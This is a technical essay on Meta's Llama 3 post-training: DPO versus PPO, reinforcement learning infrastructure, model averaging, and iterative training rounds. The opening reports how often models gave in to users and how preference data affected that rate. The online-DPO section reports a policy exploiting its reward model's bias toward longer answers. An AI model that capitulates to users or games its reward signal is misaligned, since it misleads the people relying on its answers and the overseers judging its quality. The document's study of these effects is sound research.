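Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave in 44.9% of the time on the main test, more often than OLMo 3 did after DPO, but this does not show that Meta's DPO step was responsible. Tülu 3 8B, which starts from the same Llama 3.1 base model, gave in 11.4% of the time after SFT and 7.0% after DPO. The answers in its DPO pairs came from a varied pool of models, and GPT-4-type judges chose between them. When Blank and colleagues replaced those answers with ones from the two Qwen models and repeated the DPO step, the rate rose to 27.0%. So neither the base model nor DPO in general explains a high rate, and the source of the pairs matters a great deal.

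The responses in Meta's pairs also came from different models, but people chose between them, and either model's response could win. If annotators usually preferred the model that gave in more easily, DPO could have increased the tendency to give in, even with no obvious example of it in the data. If the models gave in about equally easily, DPO would have had little effect, and if the preferred model was firmer, DPO would have reduced the tendency. Finding out would require testing Llama 3.1 just before and after DPO, but Meta has released only the base models and the finished assistants.

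## Why Meta chose DPO over PPO, and what it did afterwards

Meta was still using PPO three months before the July report. Its announcement of the April 2024 models lists supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling, PPO and DPO as the post-training methods. Both PPO and DPO used preference rankings, but Meta did not explain in the announcement how it combined the two.

Meta thought preference training helped with questions that the model struggled with but sometimes reasoned through correctly. In such cases, Meta wrote, the model "knows how to produce the right answer" but "does not know how to select it", and preference rankings teach it to select. For example, if a model solves a problem in three attempts out of ten, training on pairs of one correct and one wrong solution can make its correct solutions more likely relative to its wrong ones. If it fails every time, it has no correct solution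 to prefer, so preference training on its own answers can't help with that problem.

This account gives no reason to favor either algorithm, since Meta credited the gains in reasoning and coding to PPO and DPO together.

### Meta's reasons

By July, PPO had disappeared from the recipe. Meta's reasons come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* and from a member of the post-training team, whom Lambert quotes in Interconnects:

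- DPO needed less compute than PPO for large models.
- DPO performed better, especially on tests of instruction following such as IFEval.
- Reinforcement learning algorithms tend to be less stable and harder to scale. Meta counted managing complexity among its three main levers for building a good model, along with data and scale, and preferred simple methods for that reason.
- A simple loop suited a large team. People could work separately on areas such as code and mathematics while "funneling data into the same, simple loop". The team member added that the loop was reproducible and had performed best.

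Lambert thinks such choices are mostly about simplicity, because post-training teams were still new and building modular systems. He advises readers not to fixate on which algorithm a lab picked.

The report has no table comparing PPO with DPO, so outsiders can't tell how large the difference was or how much effort Meta put into tuning each method. Llama 3 405B scored 88.6 on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as the landlord's request for a two-sentence note. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 88.0 and GPT-4o scored 85.6. But Llama's score reflects the base model, the data and all six rounds. To isolate the algorithm's effect, Meta would have to train two copies of one SFT model on the same preference data, one with PPO and the other with DPO.

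DPO may have done better on IFEval because PPO depends on the reward model at every step. If the reward model doesn't track sentence counts accurately, it will give high scores to some responses that are too long. DPO learns directly from the preferences of annotators, who can count a few sentences correctly.

### What PPO needs at 405 billion parameters

PPO normally uses four models: the policy, the reward model, the reference model and a value model, also called a critic. The value model predicts the final score from any point in an answer, and PPO uses these predictions to help estimate which tokens made the answer better or worse than expected.

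With 16-bit weights, each parameter takes two bytes, so one copy of a 405B model takes 810 GB. An H100 GPU has 80 GB of memory, so holding the weights alone takes eleven GPUs. Training also needs memory for the gradients and the optimizer's stored values. *LlamaRL* (2025), which describes a reinforcement learning system that Meta built later, puts the gradients at the same size as the weights and the optimizer's values at twice that size. This brings the total for a 405B model to about 3,240 GB.

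DPO needs the policy and the probability that the reference model assigns to each answer in a pair. Because the pairs are fixed in advance, a developer can run the reference model over them once, store the results and remove the model from memory. This isn't possible with PPO, because the policy generates the answers during training. The table applies LlamaRL's accounting to DPO and two versions of PPO, with all figures in gigabytes.

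| | DPO | PPO, all models 405B | PPO, reward and value models 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in training | 3,240 | 3,240 | 3,240 |
| Value model in training | – | 3,240 | 64 |
| Reference model | – | 810 | 810 |
| Reward model | – | 810 | 16 |
| Extra copy of the policy for writing answers | – | 810 | 810 |
| Total | 3,240 | 8,910 | 4,940 |

These totals leave out working memory, such as the key-value cache for answers in progress, so real systems need far more. According to *LlamaRL*, PPO on Llama 3.1 405B takes at least 512 H100s, even with a reward model as small as 8B. That is only about 2% of one of the two 24,000-GPU clusters on which Meta trained the April models, so Meta could have found the GPUs. The harder problem was probably the time PPO would take over six rounds with many experiments in each.

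PPO is slow mainly because the policy has to generate answers during training. DPO can process all the tokens of an existing answer in parallel, while generating an answer of average length takes 284 sequential steps. Answer lengths also vary widely, so GPUs that finish early sit idle until the slowest answer is done. After each update, the system must send the new weights to the machines that generate the answers. *LlamaRL* reports that this took 111 seconds for a 70B model in OpenRLHF, an open-source system, and estimates more than 900 seconds for a 405B model. At that rate, copying the weights for a thousand updates would take more than ten days.

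Without PPO, Meta still had to generate a lot of text, because rejection sampling draws 10 to 30 answers per prompt, and it still needed a reward model. But the model that generates these answers has fixed weights, so Meta could spread the work over any available machines and finish it before training began.

### How Meta later reduced the cost

LlamaRL puts the generator, which writes answers, and the trainer, which updates the policy, on separate groups of GPUs, so the generator writes the next batch while the trainer learns from the current one. Each GPU sends its part of the new weights directly to the GPUs that need it, which takes about two seconds even for models with a terabyte of weights. LlamaRL also breaks up very long answers and resumes them later, so that one slow answer does not delay the batch.

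The price is that the answers are slightly out of date, because the generator is one or more updates behind. LlamaRL corrects for this with a weight on each token. If $\pi$ is the current policy and $\mu$ the older version that wrote the answer, the update is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \min\left(\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},\, \rho\right) A\; \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

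Here $A$ is the advantage, which in the simplest version is the answer's score minus the average score of answers to that prompt. Suppose the generator gave a token a probability of 0.02 and the current policy gives it 0.06. The token then counts three times as much. The limit $\rho$ stops a few such tokens from dominating the update. Meta found that values of $\rho$ between 2 and 10 worked well and prevented much of the instability it saw in large runs.

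On a 405B policy, LlamaRL was up to 10.7 times as fast as systems built like DeepSpeed-Chat, which keeps all the models on the same GPUs. The comparison favors LlamaRL because the largest model *LlamaRL* lists for DeepSpeed-Chat itself has 65 billion parameters, while another existing system, NeMo-Aligner, could already handle 405 billion.

A simpler algorithm also saves memory. The value model is unnecessary if the baseline is the average score of several answers, and a small program can replace the reward model for code or mathematics. If the developer also drops the reference model, as in LlamaRL's simplest example, only the policy and its extra copy remain. They take 4,050 GB by the table's accounting, a quarter more than DPO. Meta's first reason for avoiding reinforcement learning was therefore much weaker by 2025 than in early 2024.

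### Fresh answers or a different algorithm?

Meta's second reason, that DPO gave better results, is harder to reconcile with other evidence. In tests by Malik and colleagues, PPO roughly matched DPO with a wide range of reward models. Researchers at Meta and New York University later reviewed the literature and cited two 2024 analyses, by Xu and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, as evidence that DPO lagged behind online methods such as PPO. Online methods keep generating new answers with the current policy during training, while offline methods, including DPO in its original form, use answers collected beforehand.

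PPO and ordinary DPO therefore differ in both the loss and the freshness of the answers. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, separated the two factors by running DPO with answers of varying freshness. Offline DPO used only answers from the starting model, while online DPO generated new answers with the current policy at every training step. "Semi-online" DPO updated the generator every 5, 10 or 100 steps. They compared these with GRPO, a relative of PPO without a value model, which they ran fully online.

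All the runs started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already been through Meta's post-training. For mathematics, a program checked each final answer against the known solution, and each DPO pair consisted of a random correct answer and a random incorrect one. For chat, an 8B reward model scored answers to 1,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed the pair. The mathematics and chat results below come from separately trained models. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are chat tests judged by GPT-4-type models, and Lanchantin and colleagues used the length-corrected version of AlpacaEval.

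| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, generator updated every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, every 5 steps | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO, every step | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, every step | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

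Fresh answers made a clear difference on every test, while the choice of loss mattered less. On Math500, all the methods with fresh answers scored within two points of each other, with standard errors of more than one point. On the chat tests, online DPO did better than GRPO on AlpacaEval and worse on Arena-Hard. In mathematics, updating the generator every 100 steps worked as well as updating it at every step. For chat, updating every 100 steps was too unstable with the researchers' settings, and 32 steps already covered all the prompts once.

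Meta's DPO step in Llama 3 most resembles the offline row, except that Meta collected new pairs for each round. The experiment suggests that an 8B model still had room to improve after six such rounds, since even offline DPO raised its Math500 score by 6.3 points. But this extra training was aimed at mathematics, so it would probably have raised the score somewhat whichever algorithm Meta had used before.

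Meta also could not have made its 2024 loop much more online while relying on human comparisons. The chat runs lasted 1,500 steps. With new answers every 10 steps, annotators would have had to deliver 150 batches, which would take almost three years at Llama 2's pace of one batch a week. Online training needs an automatic scorer. In mathematics that can be a reliable program, but in chat it is usually a reward model, which makes errors. Lanchantin and colleagues saw chat answers grow longer during online training as the policy exploited the reward model's bias toward length. They reduced the effect by considering length when choosing which checkpoint to keep.

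The scorer also determines which skills the model loses. After online DPO on chat prompts alone, the Math500 score fell from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on both kinds of prompt together gave 57.3 on Math500 and 57.1 on Arena-Hard, where chat prompts alone had given 50.4. A single online run can learn from several kinds of task at once, but someone has to build a scorer for each. In Meta's loop, the people working on code or Hindi only had to supply good examples or comparisons.

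### Is DPO more stable?

Lanchantin and colleagues found that DPO training often diverged suddenly, and that increasing epsilon, a small constant in the optimizer Adam, helped. Adam divides each parameter's average gradient by its typical size plus epsilon. Suppose both are $10^{-7}$. With an epsilon of $10^{-8}$, the parameter still moves by 91% of the learning rate, although its gradient is almost zero and may be mostly noise. With an epsilon of $10^{-4}$, it moves by 0.1%. This problem may affect DPO especially, since its gradient shrinks once the model separates the two responses in a pair well.

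Online DPO also failed in another way in mathematics. When the reference model stayed fixed, answers became drastically shorter and the reward on held-out problems fell. Updating the reference model along with the generator reduced this risk. The stability of Meta's own DPO depended partly on two changes to its loss.

One of those changes was the NLL term, which keeps the chosen answers probable. Lanchantin and colleagues added it to online and semi-online DPO in mathematics and saw no benefit. In their runs, the chosen answers did not become much less likely even without it. Fresh pairs may therefore have some of the same effect as the NLL term. Pang and colleagues found the term very useful even with new pairs in each iteration, but their iterations were much longer than 100 steps, so most of their training used older answers.

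Reinforcement learning is still hard to run. *LlamaRL* describes both sudden and gradual drops in performance, which became more common when asynchronous training was combined with new architectures, several kinds of data or several modalities. Meta's third reason fairly described the tools it had in 2024, and DPO at least avoided the problems of keeping a generator and a trainer synchronized.

### The case for a higher ceiling

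In 2024, Lambert thought that DPO scales more easily but that PPO and similar online methods can ultimately perform better. A hypothetical example shows why he could be right. If a policy solves a hard problem once in 100 attempts, 16 answers collected before training have only a 15% chance of including a correct one, so the problem will probably contribute nothing. If training on other problems then raises the success rate to one in ten, 16 new answers would have an 81% chance of including a correct one. An offline method never collects those new answers, but an online method does, so it can keep moving on to problems that were previously too hard.

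This is a reason to train online, whichever loss is used. Online DPO would benefit in the same way, and it did about as well as GRPO in the experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues. Combining the DPO and GRPO losses made no substantial difference, nor did training DPO on every possible pair of correct and incorrect answers instead of one random pair. Lambert also expected online DPO to become the usual approach once developers could automate the process.

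The evidence for treating the two losses as equivalent is limited, though, because it comes from fairly short training of one 8B model, while claims about a ceiling mostly concern training with much more compute. The best evidence on those claims is indirect and comes from what Meta did with its larger models.

### Llama 4: DPO moves to the end

Meta changed the order of its post-training for Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, to light supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then online reinforcement learning, then light DPO. According to Meta, SFT and DPO can "over-constrain the model", which restricts its exploration during reinforcement learning and lowers accuracy, particularly in reasoning, coding and mathematics.

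Reinforcement learning of this kind depends on differences between the scores of answers to the same problem. Suppose a model writes eight answers, two of them correct, and each correct answer scores 1 and each wrong one 0. The average is 0.25. An answer's advantage is its score minus this average, so correct answers have an advantage of 0.75 and wrong ones −0.25. If all eight are wrong, or all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. This will happen more often if heavy fine-tuning has taught the model to solve every problem in one way. Lanchantin and colleagues had the same difficulty with DPO, which needs both a correct and a wrong answer to each problem, and had to skip about half of their mathematics problems in each batch.

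Prompts can also be uninformative because they are too easy, so Meta alternated between training Maverick and using the updated model to filter the prompts, keeping only those of medium or high difficulty. Meta reports that choosing harder prompts led to a "step change in performance". The final DPO stage had a much smaller role than in Llama 3. It dealt with "corner cases related to model response quality" and helped balance the model's reasoning against its conversational abilities. Meta published no comparison with the old order, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

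For Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion parameters, Meta described light SFT followed by large-scale reinforcement learning, and did not mention DPO. It selected hard prompts by testing how often the model solved them in several attempts, dropped prompts with zero advantage and mixed capabilities in each batch. It also varied the system instructions, which it considered crucial for preserving instruction following during training on reasoning and code. DPO had done best against PPO on instruction following in 2024, and Meta now protected that ability through its choice of training data. A new asynchronous training system made training about ten times as efficient as for earlier generations.

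### Meta's 2026 models and other recipes

Meta's next main model family is Muse. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) presents reinforcement learning as central, alongside pre-training and reasoning at the time of use. It says that large-scale reinforcement learning is "notoriously prone to instability", one of the objections in 2024, but reports that Meta's rebuilt system produces smooth and predictable gains. The announcement doesn't list all the stages of post-training or mention DPO.

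It does report how often Muse Spark solves a training problem in one attempt, and how often it succeeds at least once in 16. Both rates rose steadily with more reinforcement learning, so the model began to solve problems it used to fail 16 times in a row. If training had only taught it to select answers it could already produce within 16 attempts, as in Meta's 2024 account, only the one-attempt rate would have risen. The model may have learned new ways of solving these problems, or training may have made very rare solutions more common.

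The training also penalizes long thinking. On some tests, including the mathematics competition AIME, Muse Spark first improved by reasoning for longer. The penalty then made it solve problems with far fewer tokens, before its reasoning grew longer again and its results improved further. For the August update, Muse Spark 1.2, Meta says it "significantly scaled up training compute on coding tasks" and used a wider range of training environments (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*).

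Meta has published a fuller recipe for a smaller open model, which it released in October. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) lists three stages, none of which is DPO:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on synthetic and human-generated data.
2. On-policy distillation, in which Muse Glimmer writes answers and the larger Muse Spark supplies its own probabilities for each next token.
3. Reinforcement learning with reward models, automatic checks and measures of task success, including reinforcement learning from human feedback.

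The second stage, on-policy distillation, addresses the weakness of training a smaller student model on a teacher model's finished answers. If the student makes a mistake halfway through a task, it reaches a point that the teacher's examples may not cover. In this stage, the teacher evaluates the text that the student wrote, so its feedback includes what to do after the mistake. Meta found that adding this stage between SFT and reinforcement learning consistently gave better final results than going directly from one to the other.

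Meta also still used a form of rejection sampling for Muse Spark. It collected answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning and kept those whose reward was above a threshold. It favored answers from later in training, and kept several answers to the same prompt if they differed. For Llama 3, Meta had first picked the best answer to each prompt and then used separate quality filters to remove weak examples.

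Some open recipes outside Meta kept DPO as a middle stage. Lambert and Timbers describe how Tülu 3, from November 2024, used SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from a program that checks the answer. Meta later warned that using DPO before reinforcement learning, as Tülu 3 did, could restrict exploration. OLMo 3, from the same institute as Tülu 3, also has a DPO stage after SFT.

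Other developers go straight from SFT to reinforcement learning. *Motif 3* (2026) describes applying GRPO to SFT checkpoints. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same approach with a variant of GRPO, in separate runs for a model that answers directly and one that reasons first. Every prompt in Mellum 2's reinforcement learning data has an answer that a program can check, so its developers needed no reward model and avoided the noise one would have added. Most of Llama 3's preference data was general English conversation, which a program can't check this way.

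## Averaging models trained on different data

Meta adjusted the data mix in every round, and trying different mixes produces several models. At each reward model, SFT and DPO stage, Meta averaged models trained on different data mixes or with different hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). The usual practice is to keep only the best model.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* covers model averaging in one sentence, which cites three earlier papers. The paper doesn't report how many models Meta averaged, how it chose them, whether it weighted them equally or how much the averaging helped. Meta researchers later published an experiment on averaging models with the Llama 3 architecture.

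### The weighted mean

Suppose a developer has $k$ models of the same architecture, with weights $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$. Their weighted mean is

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i \theta_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i = 1.$$

In a uniform average, every $\lambda_i$ is $1/k$. If all the models started from the same checkpoint $\theta_0$, the formula can be rewritten, as in *THaLLE-ThaiLLM* (2026), as

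$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = \theta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i (\theta_i - \theta_0).$$

Averaging therefore keeps the checkpoint and adds the weighted mean of the changes that training made to it.

This is closely related to mixing the data. Suppose one copy of a checkpoint takes a single step of gradient descent on code and another takes one on general English, both with learning rate $\eta$. The mean of the two copies is

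$$\theta_0 - \eta\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{code}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{English}}\right),$$

which is exactly where one step on an equal mix would have led. After thousands of steps the match is only approximate, because the two copies compute their later gradients at different points. *MergeMix* (2026) uses this approximation to search for good data ratios, by averaging models trained on single domains in various proportions.

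Averaging the weights of several models produces a single model that needs no more memory or computation to run than any one of the originals. An ensemble instead runs every model on the prompt and averages their predictions. An ensemble of five 405B models would need about 4,050 GB for the weights alone and five times the computation of one model for every token.

### When the mean is better, and when it is worse

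A simple example is a network with two parameters, which multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$. It should return the input unchanged, so for an input of 1 the loss is $(ab-1)^2$.

| Model | $a$ | $b$ | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point of A and B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.130 |
| A | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.078 |
| B | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.078 |
| Mean of A and B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.036 |
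| C | −0.6 | −1.2 | 0.72 | 0.078 |
| Mean of A and C | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.09 | 1.188 |

A and B both improved on their common starting point, A by raising $a$ and B by raising $b$. Their mean has less than half the loss of either. C computes the same function as B, because flipping the signs of both $a$ and $b$ leaves their product unchanged, but the mean of A and C has about 15 times the loss of either. An ensemble of A and C would still return 0.72, since both models do.

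Averaging can fail even when the models share a starting point. If A had ended at (3, 0.24) and B at (0.24, 3), each would still have a loss of 0.078, but their mean would have a loss of 2.64.

Large networks also have many settings of the weights that compute the same function, so averaging two unrelated networks usually fails. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. When two networks started from the same random weights but saw the data in a different order, averaging their weights produced a network that did no better than guessing. When the networks shared the first part of their training, averaging caused no drop in accuracy. Models fine-tuned from one pre-trained checkpoint often end up in a single region of low loss, like A and B. Meta's SFT variants all started from the pre-trained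 checkpoint, so averaging them had a good chance of working.

### The three papers Meta cites

The oldest of the three, *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues, 2018), averages an image classifier's weights from several points in a single training run. The learning rate stays high or repeatedly rises and falls, so the weights keep moving around the edge of a region of good solutions. Their average lies nearer the middle, where the loss is flatter and the network usually does better on new images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, this "stochastic weight averaging" raised a 164-layer network's accuracy from 78.5% to 79.8% with the same amount of training. In a more extreme test with a different network and a fixed learning rate, the individual models were about 65% accurate, while their average reached 81.7%.

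Izmailov and colleagues also explained why averaging weights can approximate an ensemble. Let $\Delta_i$ be the difference between model $i$'s weights and the average of $n$ models. These differences add up to zero, so their first-order effects on the output $f$ cancel:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(\theta_i) - f(\theta_{\text{avg}}) = O(\Delta^2),$$

where $\Delta$ is the size of the largest difference. The outputs of two individual models differ by an amount proportional to $\Delta$ itself. Halving the distances between the models therefore halves their disagreements but cuts the error of this approximation to about a quarter. The argument breaks down for models that are far apart, such as A and C.

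Developers now also average checkpoints at the end of pre-training, with mixed results. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that averaging the last six checkpoints consistently gave a better model than any one of them. But in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), no average was better across the board than the best single checkpoint. The learning rate may partly explain the difference. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), averaging helped less as the learning rate fell, which makes sense because late checkpoints differ very little when the rate is low.

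Wortsman and colleagues extended averaging to separate fine-tuning runs and called the result a "model soup". They fine-tuned CLIP, a model pre-trained on images and captions, 72 times on ImageNet with random hyperparameters. A uniform soup averages all 72 models. A greedy soup starts with the most accurate model on held-out data, then adds the others in order of accuracy, keeping each one only if the soup's held-out accuracy does not fall. The greedy soup in this experiment contained five models. The last column of the table gives the average accuracy on five test sets of unusual images, such as sketches.

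| Method | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on unusual images |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Uniform soup | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Greedy soup | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Ensemble of all 72 | 81.19% | 50.77% |

The uniform soup did worse than the best model on ImageNet because it included some poor models. High learning rates were the main cause of failure, since they can move models so far apart that the loss rises between them. Gains on text were smaller. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and T5 32 times on each of four classification tasks, the greedy soup improved on the best single model by 0 to 0.8 points.

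Those models differed in their hyperparameters. The third paper comes closest to averaging across data mixes, because its models differed in their data. In *Branch-Train-Merge*, Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) trained one language model on eight kinds of text, including web pages and court opinions, then continued training eight copies of it, each on a different kind. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. At 1.3 billion parameters, the uniform average of the copies had a perplexity of 18.0 on the eight kinds of text, much worse than the 14.2 of a single model trained on everything with the same number of updates. A weighted average reached 13.4 and an ensemble 13.0.

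Li and colleagues calculated separate weights for each kind of text, based on which copies predicted it best, so court opinions and web pages each got their own averaged model. This makes the weighted average less useful for an assistant like Meta's, which needed a single model to handle every prompt. On the other hand, Meta's data mixes probably overlapped a great deal, while Li and colleagues had specialized each of their eight copies in a single kind of text.

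The shared training at the start was essential. When Li and colleagues skipped it and trained the eight models separately from identical random weights, the averaged model had a perplexity in the thousands. A successor method, *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024), averages only some of the specialized models' layers, keeps the rest as separate parts of one larger model, and trains that model further.

### Evidence from later language models

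The most relevant experiment comes from Meta's *Souper-Model* (Maiti, Budhiraja and colleagues, 2025), which trained five models with the 70B Llama 3 architecture on variations of one data mix. On a test of long documents, the models scored between 24.87% and 27.44%, with a mean of 26.70%. Averaging their weights equally produced a model that scored 27.44%, the same as the best of the five. This is useful because a developer can get that result without knowing which data mix was best. Choosing which models to include and adjusting how much each counted in the average raised the score to 28.0%. However, the researchers made those choices using scores on the same test, so some of the gain may not carry over to other documents.

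They also averaged randomly chosen models from a pool of about 500 and tested the averaged models on calling software tools. The roughly 100 averaged models had a mean accuracy of 52.75%, compared with 49.85% for the individual models.

Uniform averaging worked badly when the models differed greatly in quality. Maiti and colleagues averaged four public 70B models that different developers had built from Llama 3 for tool use. The individual models' accuracy ranged from 54.5% to 78.6%, and the uniform average reached only 68.3%. An average of three of them, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, reached 80.7%. So if Meta averaged uniformly, the result depended heavily on whether it had first removed the weaker models.

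The benefit may also depend on the stage. For the multilingual version of its Command A model, Cohere trained several copies that differed only in their random seed, which affects details such as the order of the data. *Command A* (2025) reports that averaging them helped slightly after SFT but not after preference tuning. This casts some doubt on averaging at Meta's DPO stage, though averaging has more potential to help when the models were trained on different data. Maiti and colleagues cite work by Ramé and others in which averaging reward models improved alignment.

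Other developers have published more of their recipes than Meta did. For *Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker* (2025), the developers fine-tuned one model on a balanced set of a million examples and another on 200,000 examples focused on mathematics. They averaged the two equally, then averaged the result equally with a model that had gone through reinforcement learning, which gave the three models weights of 25%, 25% and 50%. The final model combined this checkpoint with two others in proportions of 30%, 30% and 40%.

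Developers still use averaging with newer training methods. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes three reinforcement learning runs from one SFT checkpoint, one each for instruction following, tool calls and general use. Long training in a single domain made the models worse at general tasks, so the developers merged the three models. They used a variant of averaging that follows an arc between two models' weights instead of a straight line.

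### Averaging across rounds of DPO

Meta averaged models within a stage, whereas Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, averaged them across rounds and used the result only as the reference model. In iterative DPO, the policy from one round usually becomes the reference for the next. If wrong preference labels have made that policy worse, the next round measures its changes from a bad starting point. Fu and Xue replaced this reference with a weighted average of all the policies so far.

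They ran three rounds on Llama 3.2 3B. In the later rounds the current policy wrote new answers and a 13-billion-parameter reward model chose between them. To imitate annotators' mistakes, the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 10% of pairs. A small GPT-4.1 model then compared each policy's answers with those of the SFT model. All the methods used the SFT model as the reference in round 1, after which the policy won 56.8% of comparisons. The later win rates were:

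| Reference model | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Previous policy | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| Simple average of policies | 62.4% | 63.7% |
| Average with learned weights | 62.9% | 68.4% |

Fu and Xue learned the weights by freezing the old policies and adjusting only how much each one counted, so that the averaged model favored chosen answers over rejected ones. When they left out the term that kept several policies in the mix, the weights tended to settle on a single policy, and the final win rate was 63.0%.

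Fu and Xue attribute the decline in ordinary DPO to accumulated label noise. With no labels swapped, ordinary DPO did keep improving, reaching 63.9% after round 3. But the learned average reached 70.8% in that setting, so its advantage did not come only from resisting the added noise. With 30% of labels swapped, the figures were 53.2% for ordinary DPO and 58.9% for the learned average. With half swapped, the labels contained no information, and neither method clearly outperformed the SFT model.

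Llama 3 was less exposed to this problem because each round's SFT started from the pre-trained checkpoint and annotators supplied new comparisons. Errors could still pass from round to round through model-written answers in the SFT data. If Meta averaged its SFT variants before starting DPO, the reference model was probably an average too. It would have combined models trained on different data in the same round, rather than policies from successive rounds.

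## What carries over between rounds, and what six rounds achieved

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, both SFT and reward-model training start from a pre-trained checkpoint. If Meta did this in every round, no weights carried over from one round to the next. Improvements would have carried over through data, mainly selected answers generated by one round's model and used to train the next.

This is an inference, since Meta never states outright that it restarted from the base model each round. One passage about code describes fine-tuning over multiple rounds, "with each round building on the previous one", which could mean that training continued from the same weights. But Meta then explains that the improved model generates better synthetic data for the next round, which fits with restarting. Meta had also started each new version of Llama 2's chat model from the base model.

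Suppose that DPO in the second round teaches the model to write the landlord's tenants a short note instead of a long apology. The third round's model starts without that change, but it can still pick up the habit, because the second model now writes short notes and the reward model selects one as an SFT target. If no prompt in the data calls for anything similar, the habit may be lost, and flaws can disappear in the same way.

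| | What Meta does in a new round |
|---|---|
| Comparisons for the reward model | Adds the new ones to all the old ones |
| Comparisons for DPO | Switches to the newest batches |
| Model that writes answers for rejection sampling | Switches to the best recent one |
| Weights of the policy and the reward model | Apparently starts again from the pre-trained checkpoint |
| Data mix | Adjusts it to improve results across many benchmarks |
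| Prompt difficulty | Raises it, aiming at areas where the model lags |

Restarting makes the choice of SFT data more important. Through the third version of Llama 2's chat model, Meta trained each version only on answers sampled from the one before. The third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming lines. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions, which largely solved the problem. Meta doesn't say whether Llama 3's SFT data also kept selected answers from earlier rounds.

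A restart also makes it easy to switch to a better starting point. Meta was already collecting annotations in languages other than English before pre-training had finished, so a later round could have used a newer pre-trained checkpoint, though it is unknown whether any did.

Data also carried improvements between model sizes. Scialom told Latent Space that Meta used its largest model for annotation because it produced better data, and that the smaller models benefited. But the 405B model gained nothing from training on its own unchecked code. For a model to improve by training on its own outputs, the data has to include added information, such as an annotator's choice, an edit or the result of a program that tests the answer.

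### Why repeat the loop?

Meta's stated reasons for training in rounds are that fresh comparisons match the current policy better and harder prompts can target its remaining weaknesses. Stronger models also helped Meta collect larger datasets covering more complex skills, and Meta checked the data as it came in, so it could give annotators specific feedback.

Meta doesn't explain why it stopped at six rounds. It says only that it was following Llama 2, which had five versions. Scialom recalls that when his team built Llama 2, nobody had published how often to retrain a model, so the team had to work it out.

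Lambert, an observer outside Meta writing in Interconnects, thinks the rounds exist mostly for practical reasons. Annotation companies deliver data in batches, and a lab can use small training runs to check whether it is on track before all the data arrives. He counts four rounds of preference training for Nvidia's Nemotron, and says nobody knows whether there is a ceiling.

Llama 2's history fits this account. Its comparisons arrived weekly, and Meta noticed the problem with rhymes while it could still change the recipe. Meta also had each new model and its predecessor answer prompts in the next batch of annotation, which gave it a human comparison of the two without a separate round of annotation.

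These practical benefits would exist even if one large round produced an equally good model. The best evidence that repetition itself helps is an experiment by Pang and colleagues, in which a second iteration with new pairs raised accuracy more than doubling the number of pairs from the first model did.

### Smaller gains and less varied answers

*Progress or Regress?* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2024), published in the month that Meta released Llama 3.1, reported how repeated training affected three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3 8B. In each iteration, the current model wrote 50 answers to every question in a set of mathematics, code and common-sense questions with known answers. The researchers then trained it further on the correct answers, or on pairs of correct and incorrect ones. One version used only SFT, another used DPO after an initial SFT step, and a third alternated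 between the two.

Accuracy generally rose in all three versions, then leveled off or fell slightly after four or five iterations. On grade-school mathematics, the alternating version raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 66.4% to a peak of 73.3%.

Meanwhile, Wu and colleagues found that Mistral 7B's answers became more alike over the iterations in wording, in meaning and, for mathematics, in their equations. This happened among both correct and incorrect answers. It could be a problem for a loop like Llama 3's, because rejection sampling achieves little if the 20 answers it selects from are nearly the same. With Llama 2, Meta found that the best sampling temperature changed during training, and that for a later version it was 1.2 to 1.3 when sampling 10 to 100 answers.

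Wu and colleagues also gave the first fine-tuned model up to 64 attempts at the problems it had missed but later models had solved, and it solved nearly all of them. Lucky guesses probably explain some of this success on multiple-choice questions. Still, the iterations seem mainly to have made the model better at selecting answers it could already produce, which is how Meta described preference training in April 2024.

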